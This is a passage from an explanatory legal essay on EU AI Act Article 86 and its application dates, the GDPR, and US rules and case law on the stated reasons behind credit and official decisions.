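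According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. An annex lists the high-risk systems, and Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that they include systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting fraud. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so the GDPR would take precedence for the invented bank's automatic refusal.

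The wording is vaguer than the Court's reading of the GDPR. An officer might tell an applicant that the model rated her high risk and that he weighed this rating heavily. That would describe the system's role and arguably the main element of his decision, but she would know nothing about the account details. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that this should not be enough. In its view, the standard from CK's case carries over because both laws aim to let people use the explanation to defend their rights. BEUC wants companies to disclose the data they used and how those data led to the outcome.

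This is an advocate's reading, but the Act's preamble supports part of it. The preamble, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, requires an explanation that gives people a basis for exercising their rights. A false account of the main elements would give an applicant no such basis. It is less clear how far an officer who truthfully reports his own reasons must also explain the model's.

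It is also uncertain when Article 86 starts to have practical effect. Most of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the July 2026 amendments did not change this general date. The amendments, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not change Article 86 either. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that obligations they do not address keep their original dates. On paper, the right has therefore existed since August.

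However, the amendments postponed the rules that classify systems like credit models as high-risk until 2 December 2027, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. Under another amended provision, a system already on the market or in use before the high-risk rules begin falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly from that date on, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, these provisions leave the credit models that private lenders use today outside Article 86 in December 2026. They could leave the invented bank's model outside it for years, as long as the bank kept the design much the same. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, an applicant in the EU can rely more safely on the GDPR.

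### Why officials and judges face a different test

Courts usually treat the reasons of public officials differently. They check whether the stated reasons are lawful and supported by the evidence, and do not investigate what the official was thinking. In 1941, the US Supreme Court objected that lawyers had questioned a Secretary of Agriculture about how he reached a decision on stockyard charges. It compared him to a judge, whom lawyers can't question that way either. The appeal judge who ignores a trial judge's private feelings about wetlands follows the same practice.

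Courts make exceptions when evidence emerges that a stated reason was false. In 2018, US Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the next census, explaining that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. In 2019, the Supreme Court found that the evidence before him could support the decision. But it refused to let the decision stand on that explanation, which appeared contrived, and sent the matter back. Records showed that Ross had wanted the question from early on and had looked for a department to request it. In the terms used earlier, the decision was supportable but not properly made.

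Regulation B applies to human underwriters as well as machines, so the law does not simply hold machines to a higher standard than people. Under the CFPB commentary, when a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed. An underwriter who turned someone down over debts may not write "length of employment" because it sounds better. The more important difference is between a private lender, who must disclose its grounds, and a public official or judge, whose deliberations the courts protect.

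That protection exists because judges would find it harder to decide freely if they expected to be cross-examined about their thoughts, and officials might stop discussing their doubts with colleagues. Such questioning would also yield poor evidence, because people are bad at reporting what moved them. The concerns about independence and candor don't apply to a credit model. The census case depended on emails and other records that happened to survive, whereas a bank can test its model at any time.
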